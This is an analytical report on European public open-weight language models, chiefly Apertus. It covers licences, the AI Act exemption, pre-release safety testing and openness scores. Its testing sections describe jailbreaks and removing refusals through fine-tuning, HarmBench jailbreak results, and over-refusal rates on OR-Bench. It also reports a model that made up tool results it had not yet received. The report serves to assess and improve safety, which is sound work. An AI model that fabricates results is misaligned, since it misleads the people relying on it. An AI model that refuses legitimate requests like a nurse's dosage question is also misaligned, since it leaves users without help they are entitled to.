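4. The authority has now broken its contract with the company and gone beyond the permission that came with BLOOM. The company could sue, and so could whoever holds the rights in BLOOM.

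The applicants whom the model wrongly flagged could not sue under the licence, because they are not parties to it. The French state could not sue either unless it held rights in the model, because paying for computing time does not make it the licensor. It is also unclear who would act for BLOOM's developers, because BigScience was an open, unincorporated collaboration of researchers.

In a 2024 paper, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that copyright mostly does not protect model weights, since no human author chose the numbers. If they are right, a developer can enforce use restrictions only through contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. If one company passed the model on without the restrictions, they would not bind anyone who received it from that company, directly or indirectly.

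### The move to permissive licences

Responsible-use licences spread quickly at first. On Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, the share of licensed models using them rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, when they covered 41,700 models. Much of this growth came from image generators, because Stable Diffusion used such a licence. Responsible-use licences ranked only fourth by downloads.

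By May 2025 the share of licensed models with use restrictions had fallen to 12.1%, against 61.5% for conventional open-source licences, as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*. They describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models. Nearly 650,000 models had a licence by then, so 12.1% is about 78,000, almost twice the January 2024 figure. The share fell because other licences grew much faster.

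Some well-known developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. The Allen Institute first released Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, under its own ImpACT licence, which restricted how people could use the data. It then moved Dolma to a licence that requires little more than attribution. According to McDuff and colleagues, this allowed OLMo to use Apache 2.0. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Stable Diffusion's developers moved from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and then back to a restrictive one.

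Among European public projects, OpenEuroLLM put everything in the Prelude release under Apache 2.0, including the data and training logs. EuroLLM also uses Apache 2.0. The German project OpenGPT-X released Teuken in two versions in 2024, one for research only and one under Apache 2.0 for commercial use. GPT-NL is the main exception because access to it is controlled.

Under a permissive licence like Prelude's, a developer can require little of users. The consortium's warning against using the model as a chatbot is only advice, so a company could build a homework helper for children on Prelude without breaching the licence.

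McDuff and colleagues quote PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, as preferring very open models with a licence that "does not allow unethical usage".

### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, so a responsible-use licence fails it. The case for this requirement is partly about who should decide which uses are allowed. If a developer in Paris may forbid asylum work, a developer in Texas may forbid work on contraception, and users have to comply with both restrictions.

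Use restrictions can also be difficult to follow in practice. A team that combines five models with five different lists of restrictions has to comply with all of them, including clauses that cover the same harm in different words. One developer told McDuff and colleagues that users find it hard to know how one custom licence differs from another.

Supporters of these licences have two good replies. First, legislation is slow and deals badly with the faults of a particular model. McDuff and colleagues give the example of a translation system that makes many mistakes, which is harmless on holiday but dangerous when the document is a prescription. The developer knows about the fault and can exclude medical use on the day of release. Second, some developers would otherwise not release anything. The four developers interviewed by McDuff and colleagues wanted to share their work but worried about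 how people would use it, and a ready-made licence let them release it with restrictions.

To reduce the number of differing licences, the team built a website that generates them from 25 standard clauses, ten compulsory and fifteen optional. Users had created 308 licences by May 2025. The standard wording helps, but the optional clauses still allow 32,768 combinations. The team does not claim that every model needs a licence with use restrictions, and it reserves the term "open source" for licences without them.

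### Apertus and its usage policy

The Apertus team took a middle course by licensing the model under Apache 2.0 and adding a separate acceptable-use policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers normally make such policies binding by writing them into a licence or terms of service. For Apertus 1.5, Swiss AI makes the policy binding by requiring users to click a button before downloading, confirming that they have read and agree to both the Apache licence and the policy.

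Despite its name, the first version of the policy, dated 1 September 2025, contained no list of unacceptable uses. The text on EPFL's model card made users responsible for any personal data they process and advised them to apply the output filter, which was never released. It also required them to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

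This last clause could be expensive for a company that builds on Apertus. Suppose the company's chatbot recites a song and the songwriters' collecting society sues ETH Zurich as the model's developer. Apache 2.0 would stop the company from holding ETH liable, but it would not oblige the company to help ETH. Under the indemnity, ETH could ask the company to pay ETH's legal fees and any damages. The policy therefore does more to protect the universities from legal claims than to protect the public from misuse.

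Whether the policy binds someone depends on how they got the model. A person who clicked "Agree" has probably made a contract, although courts in some European countries are strict about one-sided standard terms and might not enforce an unlimited indemnity. Anyone who received a copy from somebody else has agreed only to the Apache licence. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's online forum takes the same view, pointing out that a downloader may pass the model on under Apache 2.0 and that the next recipient need not accept the policy.

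Some copies of Apertus ask users to accept its policy, and others do not. The page for *apertus v1.5 8b text*, andreasmartin's smaller version of Apertus 1.5 without image and audio input, asks users to accept the policy, as the original page does. For an earlier upload of the first version, *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*, adamo1139 removed the registration form, which had asked for a name, country and affiliation and recorded the user's location, and called it privacy-violating. That page still shows the policy, but users can download the files without agreeing to anything. In July 2026, Swiss AI's official page for the first 70-billion-parameter base model also showed no request for consent.

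Breaking the policy would not end a user's right to use the model either, because the copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable. The universities could claim money from a user who had agreed to the indemnity, but they could not use the licence to make that user stop.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the new version, nevertheless lists the policy as one of four answers to misuse, along with safety training, a channel for data-protection requests and outside testing before release. The report expressly makes no claim about whether the release documents are legally sufficient. A policy like the one from 2025 would add almost nothing against misuse, since a user could run a disinformation campaign with Apertus without breaching any of the policy's three elements. The registration step is more useful in practice, because it lets the team send updates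 to the people who run the model.

### Do use restrictions forfeit the AI Act's exemption?

The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. Because the Act does not qualify "use", a literal reading would deny the exemption to any model released under a responsible-use licence.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models allow some use restrictions in open-source licences. A licence does not qualify as open source if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, caps the number of users, or makes companies buy a separate licence for certain purposes. But developers may include safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate.

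A licence that forbade helping people to build biological weapons would therefore almost certainly keep the exemption. It is less certain that a licence with a list of restrictions like BLOOM's would. BLOOM's ban on predicting crime fits the Commission's wording well because it protects fundamental rights, but its ban on medical advice is hard to call proportionate, because it covers both a symptom checker that diagnoses cancer and a leaflet about hay fever. The research-only version of Teuken would not qualify for the exemption.

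Apertus's 2025 policy banned no uses, so it should pass on that point. But the policy included an indemnity, which is unusual alongside an open-source licence and is not covered by the Commission's examples. The registration step is also awkward. Under recital 103 of the Act, a developer that uses personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability is treated as charging for the model. Xu and colleagues explain that registration records agreement to the policy and helps the team reach users with updates. Sending updates fits the recital, but recording who accepted an indemnity fits less easily.

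A regulator would be unlikely to withdraw the exemption from a free university model over an e-mail address. Losing the exemption would also have only a modest effect on a fully open project like Apertus, apart from requiring it to appoint a representative in the EU.

### What companies put in their licences

Commercial developers follow no single pattern. The table shows the terms of several open-weight families beside those of the public models.

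| Model | Licence | Listed forbidden uses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Responsible-use licence | Yes | McDuff and colleagues |
| Llama 2 and 3 (Meta) | Meta's own licence | Yes | McDuff and colleagues |
| Gemma 1 and 2 (Google) | Google's own terms | Yes | McDuff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Responsible-use licence | Yes | McDuff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | No | McDuff and colleagues |
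| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | No, only a duty to obey the law | Open Source Initiative's forum |
| Apertus, first version | Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy | No | EPFL |
| Prelude | Apache 2.0 | No | OpenEuroLLM |

Meta's terms are the most restrictive, and some have little to do with safety. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission, and a limit of this kind disqualifies a licence from the AI Act exemption. The use policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, also withholds rights in its multimodal models from companies based in the EU, which gives European ministries a strong reason to worry about depending on foreign suppliers.

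Licences are otherwise becoming more permissive. Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi already had open-source licences without use restrictions when McDuff and colleagues did their survey, and Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4 in 2026. This weakens the case for restrictions on public models, since a company that dislikes a state-funded model's restrictions can download a stronger commercial model without them.

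### Whom would restrictions stop?

Critics say that use restrictions deter only honest companies. This seems right for misuse such as phishing, because fraud is already a crime and a gang willing to commit it will not follow a licence.

But honest companies build most of the products that affect people's lives, and some harmful uses are legal. When BLOOM came out in 2022, no EU-wide law specifically prohibited software that predicts crime from a person's profile. A vendor with a legal department might well have dropped such a product because BLOOM's licence forbade it. The AI Act has since banned such predictions if they are based on profiling alone, so the licence clause now adds less inside the EU. It could still matter in countries without such a law.

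Because honest organisations are cautious, a broad list of restrictions would also deter legitimate uses, without stopping a criminal gang. If GPT-NL had BLOOM's list, lawyers at the Netherlands Forensic Institute would have to ask whether a summary of a case file counts as text for use in law enforcement, and the safe answer would be yes. A hospital that wanted to use the model to explain discharge letters to patients would face a similar obstacle in the clause on medical advice.

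An equally strong argument for restrictions is that a permissive licence leaves the developer and its funder with no remedy for misuse. If an authoritarian government used Apertus to sort dissidents' messages, ETH Zurich could protest but would have no claim under Apache 2.0, and a university might reasonably want one.

The university would have to detect a breach of the licence before it could enforce the restrictions. Software can scan code for copies of a licensed program, but McDuff and colleagues explain that it is much less useful for showing what someone does with the program, and they call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". An open-weight model runs on the user's own computers, and a paragraph of its output usually carries no sign of where it came from. Hidden fingerprints in the weights or watermarks in the text may eventually help. The university would then have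 to sue, perhaps abroad, over weights that copyright may not protect and under clauses that no court had tested as of May 2025. A suit against a foreign government would almost certainly fail. The university would have better prospects against a European company with assets and a reputation, but that is also the kind of user that existing law reaches most easily.

A funder that needs control over use can get more of it through controlled access like GPT-NL's, but the weights are then not open. Controlled access gives more control because the builders can refuse updates to a recipient that breaks its contract.

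For a model that anyone may download, Apache 2.0 is a better default than a licence with use restrictions. The best argument for adding a restriction comes from the funders' own rules. EuroHPC's ban on military use binds only the team that received the computing time. If EuroHPC wants the ban to cover the released model, it would have to require a licence clause that extends it to users. The project might then lose its exemption under the AI Act. To keep it, the Commission would have to accept that military use as such poses a significant risk, at a time when European governments are spending heavily on defence.

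## What safety testing is done before release, and what can it achieve for open weights?

The Apertus team tested both versions of its model for bias, toxic language and compliance with harmful requests, and checked by hand whether they could help someone build a weapon or spread disinformation. The team found nothing it thought justified delaying release. OpenEuroLLM released Prelude without training it to refuse any requests. Neither the AI Act nor any known funding term sets a pass mark for models of this size, so each team decided how much testing was enough.

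Testing achieves less for open weights than for a closed service. Developers tune a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can tune it again to remove the refusals. A high refusal rate is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker could get out of the model. To find that out, testers have to examine what information the model can provide and what tasks it can do once the refusals are gone.

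### Benchmarks for the first Apertus

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran five standard tests on the chat versions of the first Apertus, which came out in September 2025:

| Test | What the score measures | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Correct answers to questions that invite a stereotype (higher is better) | 63.9 | 67.4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognition of implicitly toxic statements (higher is better) | 80.2 | 70.3 |
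| RealToxicityPrompts, 10% sample | Toxic continuations of a text (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests fulfilled (lower is better) | 35.2 | 31.9 |
| LinguaSafe | Failures with harmful content in 12 languages, weighted by severity (lower is better) | 41 to 64 | 38 to 58 |

A BBQ question might describe a young man and an old man booking tickets online and ask which found it difficult, even though the text doesn't say. Apertus did about as well on these questions as other fully open models and slightly worse than the best open-weight ones. On ToxiGen, where guessing would score about 50%, both sizes of Apertus scored below every company model in the comparison.

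LinguaSafe is the only one of the five benchmarks that tests languages other than English. Apertus's scores varied little by language. On questions about crime, the larger model scored 39.1 in English and between 38.1 and 44.0 in the other eleven languages. The LinguaSafe paper reported scores of 21 to 45 for other open-weight models on a related measure, so Apertus looks mediocre, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

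The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. The twelve tested languages include Thai, Bengali and Vietnamese, but not German, French, Italian or Romansh, the national languages of Switzerland, which funded the model. The team tuned Apertus in 149 languages and acknowledges that its safety tests do not cover them all.

Automatic scoring adds its own errors, especially outside English. In one example from the Apertus team, a user asks a chatbot to translate a Portuguese dialogue that contains a threat. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag the Portuguese, but its violence score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 higher for the English translation. A benchmark that relied on this tool would count a correct translation as a harmful answer.

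### Why HarmBench doesn't separate public from private models

HarmBench contains harmful requests in eight classes, including chemical weapons, harassment and copyright infringement. Testers send the requests as they are and also wrapped in jailbreaks, which are tricks that people have written to get around refusals. The September 2025 results, as percentages of requests fulfilled, show no consistent difference between publicly funded and private models:

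| Model | Developer | Direct requests | With jailbreaks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B preview | Publicly funded | 5.3 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Salamandra-7B | Publicly funded | 10.3 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Apertus-70B | Publicly funded | 10.3 | 36.2 | 31.9 |
| Teuken-7B | Publicly funded | 53.3 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Nonprofit | 9.7 | 25.1 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Company | 11.6 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
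| Llama-3.3-70B | Company | 24.7 | 41.6 | 38.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Company | 29.1 | 53.5 | 49.4 |

The publicly funded models score between 8.0 and 45.3, and the company models between 12.0 and 49.4. Salamandra and Teuken are both publicly funded and the same size, but their scores differ by 31 points.

The overall score also depends on the mix of tests. The published figures fit a weighting of five-sixths for jailbreaks and one-sixth for direct requests. For the larger Apertus,

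(5 × 36.2 + 10.3) ÷ 6 = 31.9

Most of this score reflects jailbreak resistance, which the team had decided not to pursue. On direct requests alone, Apertus did better than all three company models in the table.

Each developer's tuning probably explains more of the difference in results than its funding does. Even the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models differ widely, with 10.7 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 22.5 for the larger one. Teaching a model to refuse costs little compared with pretraining, and a public project can do as much or as little of it as a company. The Apertus team ran all these tests itself, so the table doesn't show what the developers of EuroLLM, Salamandra or Teuken tested before release.

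### What the team checked by hand

Because Apertus had scored in line with other open models on the benchmarks, the team also tested it on cases that language models are known to handle badly. To test weapons and military knowledge, the team used a jailbroken copy so that refusals could not hide what information the model could provide.

The weapons tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive devices. The copy produced fragments of instructions that a layperson might find credible, but none was complete or specific enough to be more useful than other sources that are quick to find. When the testers showed it instructions that experts consider dangerous, it gave generic safety warnings and did not recognise that the instructions could produce a weapon. It had a fair amount of general knowledge about military tactics but offered nothing detailed enough to use.

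To test for medical disinformation, the team asked Apertus leading questions such as "Why do wine baths cure colds?" The model mostly resisted the false premises, though less reliably in languages with little training text. The team wanted more systematic work on this but did not delay the release, because other open-weight models had done considerably worse.

Influence operations were a particular concern because Apertus writes better than most models in some small languages. Common detection tools consistently identified its output as machine-written in the languages tested, and Apertus made enough mistakes in the smallest languages and dialects for readers to notice. The detector result is weak evidence of safety because people don't run every social media post they read through a detector.

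Hernández-Cano and colleagues report finding no issue that warranted delaying release. They publish six example questions and describe their findings without counts or success rates, so other researchers would struggle to repeat the testing or judge how thorough it was.

### A stricter process for Apertus 1.5

For Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, the team made manual evaluation a formal requirement. According to Xu and colleagues, a single risk that was both serious and likely could block the release, and the decision-makers received a full report with a recommendation from the safety lead. Testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which they chose because it has less training text and a different alphabet. To assess malicious uses, they tested each candidate model both as it was and with its refusals removed.

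The copies without refusals wrote realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but the team judged that none contained enough information to build the weapon at home or added to what is already on the web. The candidates also ignored instructions hidden in images, such as white text on a white background.

The models did worse in Serbian, where they refused less often and did not consistently warn users about harmful health advice. They also failed to reliably reject the premise of an invented lawsuit against a real person, as they did in the other languages. The team accepted the faults with health advice and false claims because it considered Apertus an improvement on other open-weight models.

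The weapons test assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, so the team left out making biological and nuclear weapons, which requires special equipment or materials. This is reasonable for nuclear weapons but less so for biological ones, because someone who works in a university laboratory may already have the equipment.

The team also published no test results for some of the more ordinary risks. It did not finish adding a benchmark on people's relationships with chatbots in time. It tried manual tests on suicide and self-harm but withheld the results because it could not be sure the tests measured the right thing. It did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice, which a public authority's chatbot would often have to handle.

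The benchmark results are mixed:

| Test | First version, 8 billion | Version 1.5, 8 billion | First version, 70 billion | Version 1.5, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (lower is better) | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| BBQ (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 |
| ToxiGen (higher is better) | 70.4 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 86.8 |
| Toxic continuations in several languages (lower is better) | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
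| WMDP, questions on hazardous knowledge (no preferred direction) | 51.4 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 56.7 |

Tuning had its greatest effect on plain harmful requests. The smaller model fulfils 1.3% of them, compared with 16.2% for its predecessor, but it still fulfils 31.5% of harmful requests that use a jailbreak. The improvement on ToxiGen is less certain. The first 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.2 in the 2025 report, almost ten points higher than in the 2026 report, so the test set-up must have changed. Compared with the 2025 figure, the new model has barely improved. Toxic continuations also became more common at both sizes, although they remain fairly rare.

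The 2026 comparison still shows no clear difference between public and private models. On HarmBench, OLMo 3 7B scored 21.0, Llama 3.3 scored 39.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B scored 1.6. Harmful requests combined with images succeeded 38.0% of the time against the smaller Apertus, 28.5% against the larger one, 18.0% against Google's Gemma 4 12B and 57.9% against Pixtral 12B, from the French company Mistral.

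More refusals made the models less helpful. OR-Bench contains requests that sound harmful but are mostly legitimate, such as a nurse asking which doses of a drug are dangerous. The smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% of the hardest questions after basic instruction tuning and 81.5% after the later stages that taught it to follow the project's values. The larger model's rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Models should refuse some of these questions, so the exact rates mean little, but the increase is large enough to frustrate ordinary users and may give them a reason to remove the refusals.

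People who downloaded the model in July could not see any of these scores. Swiss AI named the safety benchmarks on the model card and promised results in a technical report, which appeared in October. The detailed manual evaluation is available only on request, because its criteria could help someone misuse the model. That is a good reason to withhold the criteria, but the team could have published the benchmark scores on the day of release.

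### Which outsiders tested Apertus before release?

Two bodies under the Swiss defence department had early access to Apertus 1.5, including the copies without refusals. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, received it to assess weapons risks, and the Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the federal armaments agency, to assess the model's overall risk. A private company, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks.

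This is government testing of a state-funded model before release, but neither body is a dedicated AI safety institute like Britain's AI Security Institute, and Xu and colleagues name no such institute among the testers.

Orange Cyberdefense found that Apertus was of limited use for attacks and well behind other common open-weight models. It also produced fixed-format output too unreliably for an attacker to automate an operation with it. Xu and colleagues report that Spiez Laboratory had access to the model but give no separate findings from the laboratory, so it is unclear whether the government's weapons experts agreed with the team's own assessment. The release decision stayed with the project, whose safety team judged that the cyber findings were not serious enough to stop the release. Nothing suggests that the two federal bodies could have vetoed it.

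Outside testing had its clearest effect in a separate trial for practical problems. A month before release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried out the weights. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model sometimes requested information from another program and then made up the answer instead of waiting for it. In a public office, such a model could present invented information as the contents of a citizen's file. The team corrected the faulty setting, and OnPrem.ai confirmed the fix before the release.

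### Does filtering the training data work better?

The Apertus team reasoned that because users can reverse the tuning of an open-weight model, refusals cannot keep dangerous knowledge from someone determined to get it. Lasting protection requires that the model never learn that knowledge. The team therefore filtered its data before pretraining and left resistance to jailbreaks to the companies and authorities that deploy the model. They can run it behind a separate filter that their users cannot remove.

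The best evidence for this reasoning comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested whether further training could restore knowledge of biological threats to models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove it. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, and they were more resistant than models with other safeguards to every type of attack but one.

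Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text also left the filtered models no better at answering questions related to biological threats, but it weakened safeguards that had been added after pretraining. This matters for a public model because most people who retrain it mean no harm. A hospital that tunes Apertus on its own letters could weaken the model's refusals without noticing, but it would not accidentally teach the model how to make a weapon.

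The protection has limits. On a single processor, the Apertus team trained its smaller model at about 5,000 tokens per second. At that speed, 300 million tokens would take

300,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 60,000 seconds

or about 17 hours. Computing time alone would therefore not stop a serious attacker from going beyond the amount tested in *Deep Ignorance*. Finding enough suitable text and knowing whether the result is correct are probably greater obstacles. Filtering also does nothing about information that a user supplies in the prompt, and it works best alongside other safeguards, as *Deep Ignorance* found when it combined them.

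The results support the Apertus team's reasoning more than its practice. The team lists filters for website opt-outs, personal data and toxic language, none of which targets knowledge about weapons. A factual article on toxins would pass the toxic-language filter because it contains no insults. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 56.7, almost the same as Llama 3.3 at 57.1. The filters therefore don't seem to have left the model with unusually little hazardous knowledge.

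The team did not try to lower this score, because WMDP overlaps with general ability. A model that understands immunology will answer some of the questions correctly, and removing too much biology could make it less useful in medicine, where it may already lack some knowledge because of opt-outs. If a fully open project publishes its filter and lists its original sources, anyone can run the filter on those sources and collect exactly the text that it removed. The project could keep this one filter private, but this would somewhat weaken its claim to full openness.

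Removing hazardous text has its full effect only if it is done before pretraining, and Apertus 1.5 started from the weights of the first version. The next opportunity is Apertus 2.0, planned for 2027 according to the roadmap described in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* If the team trains it from scratch, a narrow filter for the most dangerous biology would be worth testing on small models first, as researchers close to the project did with opt-outs.

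### Prelude and the release of unprotected base models

OpenEuroLLM states in the release announcement that Prelude has not been instruction-tuned, aligned or safety-filtered, and has "no refusal behaviour or conversational ability", so there are no refusals to remove. The consortium warns against using the model for high-stakes decisions or mistaking its fluency for accuracy. The announcement lists tests of languages and general knowledge but no safety benchmark.

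This probably makes little difference to malicious users, because they could have removed any refusals. The Apertus team publishes base models alongside its chat versions. A base model is less convenient to misuse than a chat version, though a technically able person can tune it.

HarmBench would reveal little about a model that was never meant to refuse, but other safety tests would still be useful. OpenEuroLLM could run WMDP on Prelude, since the test needs no conversation, and experts could examine the model for weapons knowledge, as they did with the Apertus copies. The results would also help everyone who builds on the base model.

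Safety tests will matter more for the tuned version the consortium has promised, because ordinary people are much more likely to use it directly. The same will apply to any chat version of the 32-billion-parameter model that OpenEuroLLM is preparing.

### Can deployers supply the missing safeguards?

A company that runs a chatbot can filter questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. It can update these filters within hours when someone finds a new jailbreak, while producing new weights takes months. It is therefore sensible in principle to leave defending against jailbreaks to deployers, provided that they actually run filters and keep them updated.

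Oleg Lavrovsky of the Apertus team told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions. One version comes from Singapore's SEA-LION project, which adapted Apertus to several Southeast Asian languages. Because even harmless tuning can weaken refusals, the Apertus team's test scores don't automatically apply to any of these versions, and each developer would need to repeat the tests.

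There is reason to doubt that public bodies will do so. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, observe that German authorities rarely choose models through systematic testing and often rely on media coverage or a preference for a domestic supplier. An authority that picks a model because it is Swiss or European may also assume that the model is therefore safe.

Dalerci and colleagues at Bundesdruckerei, the German state printing company, built a benchmark called *MÖVE*. They tested 39 models in German on administrative tasks, how often the models invented facts, and how well they matched the values of the German constitution. No model did best on everything, and size was a poor guide to quality. Such tests take place after release and do not cover weapons, but they are more relevant to a town hall's needs than HarmBench is. A public funder could pay for a version of *MÖVE* in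 each language its model is supposed to serve.

### Do models behind the frontier need less testing?

The Apertus team relies heavily on its model's limited capability, which Xu and colleagues describe, rather than alignment, as the main defence against malicious misuse. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in EPFL's release announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

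This argument is strong for misuse by experts. Someone planning a cyberattack can download a more capable open-weight model from a company, so withholding Apertus would hardly inconvenience them. Testing Apertus as intensively as a frontier model would take money from a public project without making anyone much safer. A quick comparison with models already available, like the one Orange Cyberdefense carried out, is often enough.

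The argument that weaker models are safer works less well for accidents, because they make more mistakes. On short factual questions, the smaller Apertus 1.5 gave a false answer 71.5% of the time. The larger model did so 59.6% of the time, up from 54.0% for its predecessor. A wrong answer about a drug interaction can hurt someone even if the model is too weak to help a terrorist. Public projects aim their models at schools, hospitals and government offices, so they have more reason than most developers to test for accidental harm.

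A model that lags behind others in English can still lead in a small language. In a blind comparison of translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, human judges gave the smaller Apertus 1.5 model a score of 77.1 out of 100. EuroLLM 22B got 3.5 and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B got 0.0. Few people would run a disinformation campaign in Romansh, but a public model may also lead in larger languages that companies neglect. Supporting such languages is one of the main reasons for public funding, but a public model is also most likely to give an attacker something new in these languages. The Apertus tests found the weakest safeguards there too.

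Comparisons with existing models can also lower the standard over time. The Apertus team accepted weaknesses in both versions' health advice because other open-weight models were worse. If the next developer uses Apertus as its benchmark and reasons the same way, every release can pass without any model becoming good enough. A fixed minimum would prevent this, such as a requirement that a model warn against a list of known dangerous remedies in every language its developers advertise.

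Public funders could reasonably ask for less testing of expert misuse while a model is clearly less capable than the open-weight models already available, and more testing of everyday harm in the languages it serves. They would need to repeat the capability comparison at each release. EUROPA's planned model, with at least 400 billion parameters, may be too capable to qualify for the reduced testing, and the AI Act would probably require adversarial testing of it anyway.

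## How open are these releases, and can outsiders verify what is claimed?

In June 2026 researchers compared how much the developers of 39 language models disclose about them. The larger Apertus model came first, but several models with secret training data scored almost as well as the smaller Apertus model, because the comparison mostly rewards documentation. When developers publish their training data, outsiders can search it and find mistakes, but they still cannot prove that a model as large as Apertus was trained on that data. Publishing the data may also make developers easier to sue.

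### How openness is scored

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI is a pass-or-fail standard. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), version 1.0 requires developers to release the weights, the code and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. The German project Soofi relies on the option to describe data instead of releasing it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* says that Soofi's model meets the definition even though the project withholds a commercial press archive from its training data release. The paper also says that the model fails stricter proposals for a European definition, under which anyone must be free to redistribute every training token.

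The Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes: Open Model, Open Tooling and, for the most complete releases, Open Science. The Generative AI Commons, a group at the LF AI & Data Foundation, developed it in response to developers who call a model open without making clear which parts are. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) explains that the framework covers 17 components, including code, data and documentation, and suggests open licences for each. According to an argument reported in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), classes are better than a calculated score because they show developers what to release next to move up. Classes can also prevent a developer from making up for secret data with a good model card, which is possible in any index that adds up points.

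The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of the training data to the effects of the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index leaves out public developers, so Apertus and EuroLLM have no score. Twenty indicators concern training data, but only two of these cover whether outsiders can access the data and replicate it. A public project would also struggle with the usage indicators, because it cannot see how people use downloaded weights.

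Another way to compare public and private models is by which parts their developers have published. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) classified models this way in October 2026, looking at the weights, the data and the "pipeline" (the code and documentation needed to understand how the developer built the model). The table shows some of the models whose weights are public.

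| What the developer publishes | National projects | Companies and nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, data and pipeline | Apertus 1.5, Lucie (France), Poro (Finland), LLM-jp (Japan) | OLMo, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, Apple's OpenELM |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) | None listed |
| Weights and data | SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) | Zamba2 |
| Weights only | BgGPT (Bulgaria), SEA-LION v3 (Singapore) | Llama 4, Gemma 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 |

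National projects appear in every row, so state backing doesn't guarantee open data. Some companies publish as much as the Apertus team. The top row includes models with incomplete data. Nvidia withholds text it has no right to redistribute, and some of Poro's datasets are not publicly accessible or have lost their licences.

### The MÖVE transparency scores

The most useful direct comparison is part of *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark. Dalerci and colleagues asked 21 questions about each of 39 models and gave up to two points per answer, for a maximum of 42. They took 20 questions from the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice and added one on whether the developer had signed the Code. Two people scored each model from the developer's website, model card and technical papers. An automated assistant then scored the same answers, and a team member reviewed the 27.4% on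 which it disagreed with the human scorers.

Because Apertus's developers have not signed the Code, they could score at most 40. The last column of this table leaves that question out.

| Model | Developer | Score out of 42 | Without the Code question, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI | 38 | 38 |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss AI | 32 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Meta | 31 | 31 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 27B | Google | 31 | 29 |
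| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | OpenAI | 31 | 29 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 31 | 29 |
| Average of all 39 models | | 26.9 | 26.0 |

Two other publicly funded models in the study, Teuken 7B and EuroLLM 9B, scored below 31. European models averaged 25.6 and American ones 28.4, although the samples were small and uneven. Apertus's result is therefore better evidence about the Swiss team's own effort than about public or European models in general.

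A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a developer broke the law either, because the AI Act's open-source exemption covers most of the documentation on that form. The assessors also relied on what developers had written about their own models, so a false statement could have earned full marks if it was clear and detailed.

### Why the two Apertus models are six points apart

The six-point gap between the two Apertus models is surprising, because the same team built both by the same process and described them in the same report. The most likely explanation is the three questions on computing and energy, which are worth exactly six points. They cover how much computation the training took, how much energy it used and how the developer worked that out.

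EPFL answers all three for the larger model. Its technical report gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and explains the energy estimate. The same passage gives no separate figures for the smaller model. The whole gap would be explained if the assessors awarded all six points to the 70-billion-parameter model and none to the smaller one. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and several smaller deductions could produce the same total.

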